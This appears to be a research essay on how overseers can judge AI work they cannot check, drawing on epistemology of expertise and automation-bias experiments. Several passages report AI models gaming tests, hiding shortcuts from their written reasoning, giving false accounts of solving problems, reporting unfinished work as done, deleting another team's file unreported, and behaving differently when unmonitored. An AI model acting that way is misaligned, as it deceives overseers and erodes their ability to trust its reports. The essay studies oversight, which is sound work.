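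Any clue that accompanies good work more often than bad can help in the same way. In the example, the odds that an item is good start at 9 to 1, and accepting it is worthwhile once they exceed *L* / *B*, or 10 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a clue that is *k* times as common with good work as with bad multiplies the odds by *k*. Approval by her old check had a *k* of 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75, while a worthless clue has a *k* of 1. Weak indirect evidence can matter when the odds are close to the threshold. Here, a clue with a *k* of 1.2 would be enough to change her decision, because it would raise the odds to 10.8 to 1.

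### Evidence about the source

Philosophers have studied a similar problem for people who consult experts. Plato asked whether someone who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) considers a novice who has to decide which of two supposed experts to believe when they disagree. Goldman thinks a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. He therefore finds John Hardwig's description of a layperson's reliance on experts as necessarily blind too pessimistic.

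Goldman discusses five sources of such evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. All of them have counterparts for AI systems.

An overseer needs more from this evidence than Goldman's novice, who wants to know which of two experts is more credible. If one AI system is right 85% of the time and another 70%, an overseer who correctly picks the better one still loses by accepting its work when the threshold for acceptance is 90.9%. Some philosophers also doubt that the novice's problem has a useful solution, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem. An overseer can't suspend judgment about an AI's work the way a private citizen often can about a scientific dispute, because leaving the work undecided has the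 same effect as rejecting it.

### Arguments and written reasoning

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice has no way of knowing whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can find out. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, so novices can seldom judge them directly. A novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

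These signs are very weak evidence when the speaker is a language model, because it is fluent even when wrong and can produce some answer to almost any objection. If bad work comes with a fluent defence about as often as good work does, the defence has a *k* close to 1. Debate between AI systems is meant to make arguments informative again, but it helps the overseer only if true claims are easier than false ones to defend to someone who can't judge the details.

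The reasoning that many models write out before they answer looks more promising. It may include a plan to edit the tests so that a faulty program passes. An overseer needs no expertise to see that this is cheating, so the plan is exoteric in Goldman's terms, even though the program itself is esoteric.

Training can spoil this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google unintentionally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on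 reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Both runs were small-scale experiments, and Google did not use the penalised run for any production model.

The formula gives an idea of how much damage this does. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are honest and their reasoning never mentions a shortcut, that the other 10 are bad only because they use shortcuts, and that the overseer accepts every answer whose reasoning mentions no shortcut. At the start of the run she would accept the 90 honest answers and about one bad one, so 98.8% of what she accepted would be good. By the end she would accept between three and four bad ones, and the good share would be 96.1%. Both figures are above her threshold of 90.9%, so the written reasoning in Google's run was still worth reading, although it had become worse evidence. Silence about shortcuts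 would stop being a good enough reason to accept an answer once the model left nine in ten of them unmentioned.

Other training methods may do more harm. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used openly available models to reproduce earlier experiments on cheating. When training included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behaviour, models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described actually solving the problem. A false account is worse than no account, because an overseer who reads it will become more confident in the answer.

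Models also differ in how much they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for such control did not yet exist. An overseer who trusted the model's reasoning at the time could not have known how easily the model could have adjusted it.

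People may have less reasoning to read from future systems. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

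### Agreement between systems

An overseer who can't judge an answer might ask a second AI system, or ten more. Goldman shows with a short calculation that their agreement may provide no evidence that the answer is right.

Suppose an AI reviewer approves 90% of good programs and 30% of bad ones. Its approval has a *k* of 3, so if the odds that a program is good start at 9 to 1, approval raises them to 27 to 1. The *k* of a second reviewer's approval depends on how often it approves the good programs that the first approved, compared with the bad ones. If the second reviewer is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, its approval also has a *k* of 3, and the odds rise to 81 to 1. If it is an exact copy of the first, it always agrees, so its *k* is 1 and the odds stay at 27 to 1. If it shares most of the first reviewer's mistakes, it might approve 95% of the good programs that the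 first approved and 80% of the bad ones. Its approval would then raise the odds only to about 32 to 1.

Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The agreement of a thousand such followers adds no evidence to the guru's word, even if he is usually right. A follower who agrees only some of the time adds none either, unless he is more likely to agree when the guru is right. AI systems can fit this example more closely than any human followers, since a company can run a thousand identical copies of one model. Running the same model several times may still catch random errors, which vary between runs, but not consistent ones. Models from different companies are more independent, but they may have learned the same errors from similar training data.

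In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that agreement without independence is always worthless. If people choose their guru carefully, for example, a large following would be evidence that the guru is reliable, even if the followers add nothing on any particular question. The same could be true of an AI system that many firms adopted after running their own trials. But copies of a model have not chosen to agree with it, so Coady's objection does not strengthen the case for polling them.

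Human experts would be more independent of the AI, though they can share blind spots with each other. They also have to agree more often than chance would predict, and in the *TASTE* study of research proposals described above, experienced researchers barely did so before talking to each other.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats a degree or licence as a kind of agreement, because established experts award it when they are satisfied that the trainee has mastered their methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalents for AI are benchmark scores and reports from outside evaluators.

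A good exam result is stronger evidence about a person than about an AI system. Someone who passes a medical exam has usually also spent years around patients, and people who have the abilities the exam tests tend to have others it doesn't test. A language model can do very well on the exam without those other abilities. The result also applies to the version that took the exam, and the company may have changed the model since.

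Outside appraisers need access to material they can examine. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the 24 systems for automating research they looked at had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Automated reviewers judged some of the systems' papers, and these reviewers may have the same weaknesses as the systems that wrote them. Ding and colleagues also cite the early case of ChemCrow, an AI agent for chemistry built on GPT-4, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

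Interests are easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knew no oncology could use the sponsor's name to decide how much weight to give a favourable result.

An AI model's training rewarded some kinds of answer over others, and this can bias its work much as owning shares in a drug company can bias a person's. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) studied specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of its instructions or scoring system without doing what people wanted. Developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to teach abilities they can't verify, because the training may reward gaming instead.

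Knowing what training rewarded helps an overseer decide which of a model's statements to discount. If training rewarded finished tasks, the model's claim that it has finished is weak evidence. An admission that it could not finish is more credible, for the same reason that people believe a car salesman who mentions a fault in the car. This knowledge doesn't help the overseer choose between two models shaped by the same pressures. Goldman sees the same difficulty when a whole research field shares a bias, since a novice then gains little by consulting another of its members.

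### From tasks with answers to tasks without

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. Although checking past answers may require expertise that the novice lacks, he points out that some statements only experts can assess at first can later be checked by anyone. In 2001 very few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to look up and see. A novice who watches someone get many such predictions right can infer that this person knows something, without learning any astronomy.

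Repairs work the same way, because the owner of a broken air conditioner can tell whether it runs again. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor repeatedly picks an effective medicine out of tens of thousands.

AI systems can build up such records quickly, and the records can differ widely. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repetitions of each variant. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An overseer can use a difference that large without understanding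 either model's work.

In these tests, somebody could tell whether the agent had cheated. An overseer wants to apply the results to work that nobody can check, but this is justified only if the system does about as well on that work.

A model that does well on tasks people can check may not do as well on tasks they can't. The checkable tasks may be easier, or just different. Developers can also train a model much more effectively on tasks with a score, so its ability may have grown most where checks exist. The earlier comparison of *TasteVal* and *TASTE* is consistent with this, since leading models beat human experts at research with a measurable result but did badly at judging proposals that nobody had tried.

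A harder problem arises if the system behaves differently when it can't be caught. Let *r* be its success rate on checked tasks, *p* the probability that it is a system of this kind, and *s* the success rate such a system would have on unchecked tasks. The overseer's best estimate for the unchecked tasks is:

*q* = (1 − *p*)*r* + *ps*

Suppose the system got 990 of 1,000 checked tasks right, so *r* is 99%, and suppose *s* is 50%. If the overseer thinks *p* is 10%, then *q* is 94.1% and she should accept everything under the payoffs used earlier. If she thinks *p* is 20%, then *q* is 89.2% and she should accept nothing. Checking another million tasks would not help her choose, because both kinds of system would do equally well on them. A good record on checked tasks therefore has a *k* of 1 for the question of how the system behaves when nobody can check.

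A bad test record is more informative than a good one. A system that cheats on tests where it might be caught will probably also cheat where it can't be. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) treats cheating in such tests as a warning about more important work. The overseer can therefore use the Gray Swan results to rule out Gemini 3.8 Flash with some confidence, but the results give her a weaker reason to trust GPT-6.2 Astra on work that nobody can check.

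There is some evidence that real systems behave differently when they think nobody can catch them. *why do models task game* found that in one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, beliefs about oversight and about the grader's ability causally influenced whether it collected credit for tasks without doing them as intended. OpenAI has found that models reason more about feedback and oversight as training goes on, even when the scenario mentions neither. It calls this reasoning "metagaming" and does not consider it harmful in itself, but a model would have to reason in this way to get around monitoring on purpose. The reasoning may also stop appearing in the model's written text as training continues.

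This shows that *p* is not zero for at least one model, so an overseer can't assume that a success rate measured on tasks people can check also holds for tasks they can't. The evidence doesn't establish that the best current models selectively do bad work on tasks that nobody can check.

The inference is much safer when somebody could check the work but usually doesn't. If the overseer checks a random sample that the system can't predict, the system's record on the sample is a fair estimate of its record on the rest. Audits and seeded errors use this idea. With ten-year strategies, nobody can check any of the sample in time. The overseer could still give the system checkable tasks that look uncheckable, to test whether it behaves differently when it believes nobody is checking. She would learn something about *p*, provided the system didn't recognize that the tasks were checkable.

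### Subjects with no outside test

Some subjects may have no track record that an outsider can interpret. Nguyen (2018), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a subject a cognitive island if people need expertise in it to recognise its experts. A subject is an island only if it offers no test whose result an outsider can interpret and has no link to another subject that offers one. Nguyen suggests morality and aesthetics as likely islands and mentions philosophy and macroeconomics as possible ones.

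Axe-throwing is at the other extreme, since anyone can see whether the axe hit the target. Particle physics is in between. Few people can judge its results, but nuclear engineers rely on them, and anyone can see that reactors work. Outsiders can therefore trust the physicists by way of the engineers.

Outsiders can gain the ability to check work in a field they previously could not judge. Nguyen wrote that non-experts could not tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. Proof checkers such as Lean now let outsiders check a proof, though not necessarily the wording of the theorem. There has been no comparable advance for most of the work that companies and governments want from AI.

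Business strategy isn't a perfect island, because a company can eventually go bankrupt in public. Nguyen calls such cases "cognitive swamps", where tests and links exist but are so obscure or difficult that the subject works like an island for a while. Nguyen suggests high-end finance before the mortgage crash as an example. An overseer in a swamp will eventually get evidence about the AI's advice, but perhaps long after she has acted on it.

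Nguyen thinks that expert advice can still be useful on an island, because people who know something about a subject can recognise others who know more. A student may repeatedly find, on reflection, that an adviser's arguments are better than the student's own. Someone with a blind spot can rely on a friend who has shown good judgment about related matters. An experienced manager could rely on an AI system in both ways, even for strategy.

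This method depends on the manager's own judgment being roughly right to begin with. If her judgment is badly wrong, she will find the wrong advisers impressive, and their agreement will make her more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that people can fall into it without laziness or bad faith, even while they seek advice and check their views against those of others.

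AI could make the trap worse. A human adviser may be persuasive because their arguments are good, but RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate, as in the experiment described earlier. Finding an AI's argument better than one's own is therefore weaker evidence of its quality than it would be with Nguyen's adviser. A model that tends to flatter its users would also agree with the manager's mistakes more readily than most colleagues would.

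Nguyen identifies a further problem for institutions, which need credentials that everyone accepts. On an island, people with different views will choose different experts and have no neutral way to settle who chose correctly. Two ministers who disagree about economic policy might each prefer the AI system whose advice sounds sensible to them. Testing the systems would not resolve this if the ministers also disagreed about which answers were correct.

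### Doctors and engineers

People routinely trust doctors and engineers without checking their work, so it may seem unreasonable to demand more of AI. Most passengers board a plane even though they could not find a mistake in the design of its wings.

Passengers don't need to check a plane's design, because they have good evidence about the field as a whole. Nguyen points out that planes rarely fall out of the sky, which gives outsiders a reason to trust aeronautical engineering, and therefore its licences and its reviews of individual engineers. Goldman adds that people with a proven record can teach their methods to trainees and vouch for others they did not train. This gives outsiders a reason to trust a new engineer with no record, if engineers who have one trained or vouch for them. Medicine is harder for a single patient to judge, since many illnesses get better without treatment, but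 clinical trials can compare treated patients with similar untreated ones.

AI can earn trust in the same way wherever its work has visible results. If AI systems designed aircraft for thirty years and the planes flew safely, passengers would have as good a reason to trust the systems as they now have to trust engineers. AI might build that record sooner, since one system can do far more work in a year than any person. But the record of human engineers doesn't by itself justify trusting an AI system. It helps justify trusting a trainee, who learns the methods that produced the safe planes and works under people who use them. A model that has learned from engineers' writing can imitate their explanations without necessarily using their methods, so someone would have to test whether its designs are as safe.

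People also defer to human experts whose work has no good outside test, and sometimes they shouldn't. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the real expertise of mental health practitioners was very much in doubt despite their many credentials. A strategy consultant's clients may likewise have little more to go on than the consultant's confidence and reputation. An AI system's advice might be no worse than the consultant's, but its clients would have no better way to judge it.

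## Deference in experiments with AI advice

People also defer to machines whose answers they could easily check. Psychologists study this by giving people an automated adviser, making it wrong some of the time, and counting how often they follow its advice.

### Errors of omission and commission

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people performing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Their research divides automation bias into two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An error of commission is following the machine's bad advice without checking other evidence, or despite evidence against it.

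In the experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty students each used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Over the session, 100 events called for a response, such as pressing a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

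Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they could have caught every one by checking the gauges or map.

The students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gave 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and 6.2 fewer on the 12 where it failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nonetheless presented the results as a warning about cockpit design.

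The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, but they still relied on it when it was wrong. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks tended to make more errors of both kinds.

In a follow-up with 144 students, two-person crews did no better than people working alone. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them made fewer errors of commission, following an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the explanation made no difference to omissions.

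### Complacency and sensible reliance

Researchers disagree about whether automation bias is the same as complacency. Complacency usually means not monitoring closely enough, while automation bias concerns the decision. A pilot who stops looking at the gauges is complacent, but one who sees that a gauge contradicts the computer and follows the computer anyway shows automation bias without complacency. Both are often involved when people fail to act because the automation didn't alert them to a problem. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses the terms interchangeably, as earlier reviews did.

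Experiments with AI advice should distinguish automation bias from sensible reliance. Suppose a radiologist working alone classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI system classifies 90% correctly. If she always follows the AI, her accuracy rises to 90%, but she repeats all of its errors. A researcher who tested her only on the images the AI got wrong would see her accuracy fall to zero and might conclude that the AI had made her a worse radiologist.

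Lower accuracy when the AI is wrong is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself. The case is stronger if the person had better evidence easily available, or if their work got worse overall. Skitka's students had better evidence in front of them, though their overall results improved. They also don't seem to have made good use of the attention they saved, since their joystick tracking was not significantly better than that of students without the aid.

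### Mammograms

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026) found a large effect among experienced professionals. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they interpreted the same 60 with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 cancer-free cases.

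The readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without AI, and 39% when they worked with it. They cleared a median of 21% of the AI's false alarms without AI, and 39% with it.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib, who attributes the undetected cancers to reduced search. A drop of about 6% in how often the eyes settle seems too small to explain so large a loss, so the readers may also have looked at some cancers and dismissed them.

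An editorial in the journal may have been too generous in crediting the readers with good judgment about the false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one cancer-free case in which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region unaided and only two did so with AI. The AI had marked three regions but gave them low scores of 35, 35 and 10. A reader could easily have found those scores reassuring. If so, the improvement came from following the AI rather than resisting it.

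A drop in readers' willingness to report a suspicion could also explain both results. They reported fewer suspicions in the second round, both on the missed cancers and on the false alarms. In signal detection theory, such a shift lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. The AI may have caused it, but the unaided round always came first, so the readers might have changed anyway.

The AI missed 35% of the cancers in this set because the researchers chose the cases to include many errors. If it missed 10% in ordinary use, a 32-point fall in sensitivity on those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, and a gain of 3.6 points on the other 90% would offset that. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane points to a second study, published in *Radiology* a week later, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards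 that of breast specialists. The two findings are compatible because AI can help radiologists detect most cancers while making them less likely to catch the ones it misses.

### Secretly altered recommendations

Pesapane led an experiment with seeded errors, which are known mistakes that researchers mix into real work to see whether people catch them. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times: unaided, with an AI recommendation, and with the recommendation plus a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI. The researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. The categories came from a scale similar to BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks.

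When the altered recommendation appeared before the radiologists decided, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When it appeared afterwards, they changed a correct first reading to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The comparison is rough because the two rates count slightly different things. Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before they see the AI's, but this seems to have helped little in this experiment.

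With heatmaps, the rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. The heatmaps may not have caused this drop, because they always came in the last round, when the radiologists had already seen the examinations twice. The rates without heatmaps may overstate deference. Radiologists often differ by one category, so some who agreed with an altered recommendation might have chosen the same category unaided.

When altered recommendations came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed them in 41.7% of cases and the two most experienced in 30.0%. A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found a similar pattern in larger groups. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were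 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Nobody read the images without suggestions, so part of each gap reflects the help that correct suggestions gave.

Experience made an even bigger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested how readers responded to an AI's false alarms on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. The study had only nine readers, so it gives little idea of how much experience is enough.

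### School marks with an AI label

In the medical experiments, the AI gave people new information as well as a reason to defer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolated the effect of the AI label by keeping the advice the same. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an AI had.

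In the harsh version, four answers were right and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one answer was right and the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far these were from the fair mark, a distance they call the fairness gap.

When the suggested mark was too harsh, the average gap was 1.39 points under the human label and 1.59 under the AI label, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14% of the gap under the human label. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%.

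When the mark was too lenient, the gap was 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, which is not a significant difference. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so it doesn't exclude an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between the harsh and lenient versions.

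Having a suggested mark mattered more than who gave it. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off, and the average gaps were between 46% and 64% of that, even though the list made the fair mark easy to work out. Goulas and colleagues did not test teachers without a suggested mark, so some of the gap may reflect how these teachers would grade anyway. Even so, much of the apparent deference to AI in other experiments may be deference to any suggested answer, whatever its source.

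Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. In their statistical analysis, the grader's perceived ability accounts for most of the label's effect. This explanation is doubtful because teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may have been justifying those marks.

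The effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who know technology well make better overseers.

### The effort of correcting a figure

Overseers may also accept bad work because rejecting it creates more work for them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026, *Harvard Data Science Review*) tested this with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures taken from ten tables in company reports. The figures were presented as an AI's work, but the researchers had written them by hand to imitate common AI errors. Each table appeared on the same screen as its figure, and four of the last seven figures were wrong.

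Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect, while the other half only had to click. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. The extra work made people less willing to reject a figure, but no worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones.

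The researchers also varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. This had no meaningful effect on how people handled the other seven. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants also had no meaningful effect. The bonus was small and most people could expect not to get it, so the result is weak evidence of what a serious incentive would do.

People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. About 1,230 participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier. The sceptics among them caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Scepticism would also help less if nearly all the figures were correct.

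### Thirty-five experiments

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments from January 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven were in healthcare, and others covered national security, finance, hiring and public administration. Researchers most often measured automation bias by how often people agreed with wrong recommendations. In one experiment, 30 doctors read electrocardiograms. Wrong automated diagnoses cut accuracy from 85% to 42% among cardiology trainees and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors.

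Professional experience reduced overreliance more consistently than any other factor, but did not eliminate it. In one experiment, people relied more on a system if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses, but Beck and colleagues found no lasting effect of the first few answers. In another study, people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, those with little knowledge tended to avoid it, and those with a great deal were the most balanced.

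Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one of them, people deciding whether to end teachers' contracts followed the algorithm's advice selectively, when it matched ethnic stereotypes. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

The review can't show how common automation bias is, because Romeo and Conti searched for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance" and included only studies that focused on it. They also did not combine the results into a single estimate. In a much-cited 2012 review, Kate Goddard and colleagues estimated that wrong advice from clinical decision aids raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would get 20% of decisions wrong unaided would get about 25% wrong after bad advice. In the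 *Radiology* experiment, the share of AI-missed cancers that readers also missed more than doubled, from 29% to 61%. This difference doesn't show that deference has grown, because the 2012 figure is for earlier and simpler systems and the two studies used very different cases.

### Failing to check and being unable to check

Several of the results look more alike when they are on the same scale, the share of the machine's errors that people let through:

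| Experiment and type of error | How people could have found it | Let through with machine advice | Let through without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka: unannounced event | Look at the gauges or map | 41% | 3% |
| Skitka: wrong instruction | Look at the gauges or map | 65% | Does not apply |
| Taib and colleagues: missed cancer | Search the whole image | 61% | 29% |
| Beck and colleagues: altered digits | Compare with the table on screen | 18% | Not tested |
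| Beck and colleagues: right number, wrong year or category | Compare with the table on screen | About 23% | Not tested |
| Beck and colleagues: breach of the reporting rules | Understand and apply the rules on screen | 69% | Not tested |

In most of these cases, people could have found the error with the skills and information they had. The students without an aid caught nearly all of the same events, and the radiologists working alone found most of the cancers. The experiments therefore mainly measure how often people fail to check, or fail to act on what they see. Their results are not estimates of what happens when a task is beyond the overseer's ability.

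Some people check an AI's advice, reach the right answer and still follow the AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents classified breast images and chose what to do next for each patient. They changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases that they had classified correctly despite a wrong AI estimate.

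People don't always correct their mistakes when they see the results of their decisions. DHInsights reports experiments in which an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how well a treatment would work for them. Doctors treated the patients and saw who recovered. In the second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors still didn't notice. They did no better than lay people had done in an earlier study. An overseer who gets feedback may therefore need help comparing outcomes with and without the AI's advice.

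The last row of the table comes closest to a case where participants were unable to check the figure. The reporting rules were on the screen, but few participants understood carbon accounting well enough to apply them. In another table, the suggested figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it. On these difficult tables, people accepted wrong figures more often than the right one, so their approval was not a useful guide to which figures were correct. This evidence comes from very few tables, but it suggests how verification collapse might look among people who are trying to do the job properly.

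The high error rates in these tests make it hard to predict what happens at work. Errors at work are usually rarer, so deference does less damage per case. But people who have watched a system succeed for months may check less than volunteers in an experiment, who have reason to expect mistakes. In her editorial on the *Radiology* study, Paola Clauser warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. The experiments with specialists were also small, with between six and 30 participants. The two with thousands of people used either a single school exercise or ten tables, and the answers affected no real student or company.

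The experiments differ on which errors people find easiest to resist. Romeo and Conti cite a study in which people found it harder to notice a target the AI had missed than a false alarm, which fits the usual reading of the *Radiology* results. A reader can check a false alarm by looking at the place the AI flagged, but has to search the whole image to find a miss. In the flight simulator, however, students followed wrong instructions more often than they missed unannounced events, and false alarms swayed the inexperienced readers of brain scans. People supervising AI agents face both problems, because an agent can take a wrong step or leave out a necessary one, and only the wrong step appears in the record of its actions.

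## What people do when they supervise AI agents

Someone who supervises an AI agent has to judge a whole job, whereas a radiologist with an AI tool judges one recommendation at a time, with the image in front of her. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, each instruction from a user led to about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and 2,400 words of output. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Small error rates add up over a series of actions. If each action is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, a series of ten contains at least one mistake almost one time in ten.

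Supervisors can step in at several points. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed software developers and found that they set limits before the agent starts, plan the work with it, watch it run and review the result. Most of the available evidence is about approval prompts during the work and review of the finished product.

An agent shows an approval prompt when it pauses to ask for permission, for instance to run a command or change a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that these prompts usually show the command rather than its effect on the user's files. Approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code the script contains. A user who reads the prompt without opening the script has reviewed the request but has not verified what the code will do.

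An agent's finished work is hard to judge because it looks complete. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% said agents often reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken. More than two-thirds agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code.

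### Programmers and hidden defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested what programmers do with a finished product that is subtly wrong. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent produced one correct function, one with a hidden defect and one that visibly failed. Before handing in a function, participants had to run automatic checks, which the researchers had warned them covered only basic functionality. The functions with hidden defects passed these checks, while the visible failures did not and came with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

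One function was supposed to add up members' charges, but it had a hidden defect and ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Over both rounds, they handed in 43 of the 71 faulty functions without fixing them, a false acceptance rate of 61%. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence in the first round was nearly as high when they failed (4.12) as when they succeeded (4.30), so it was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar gap with a new interface for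 reviewing agents, which made people quicker but not meaningfully more accurate.

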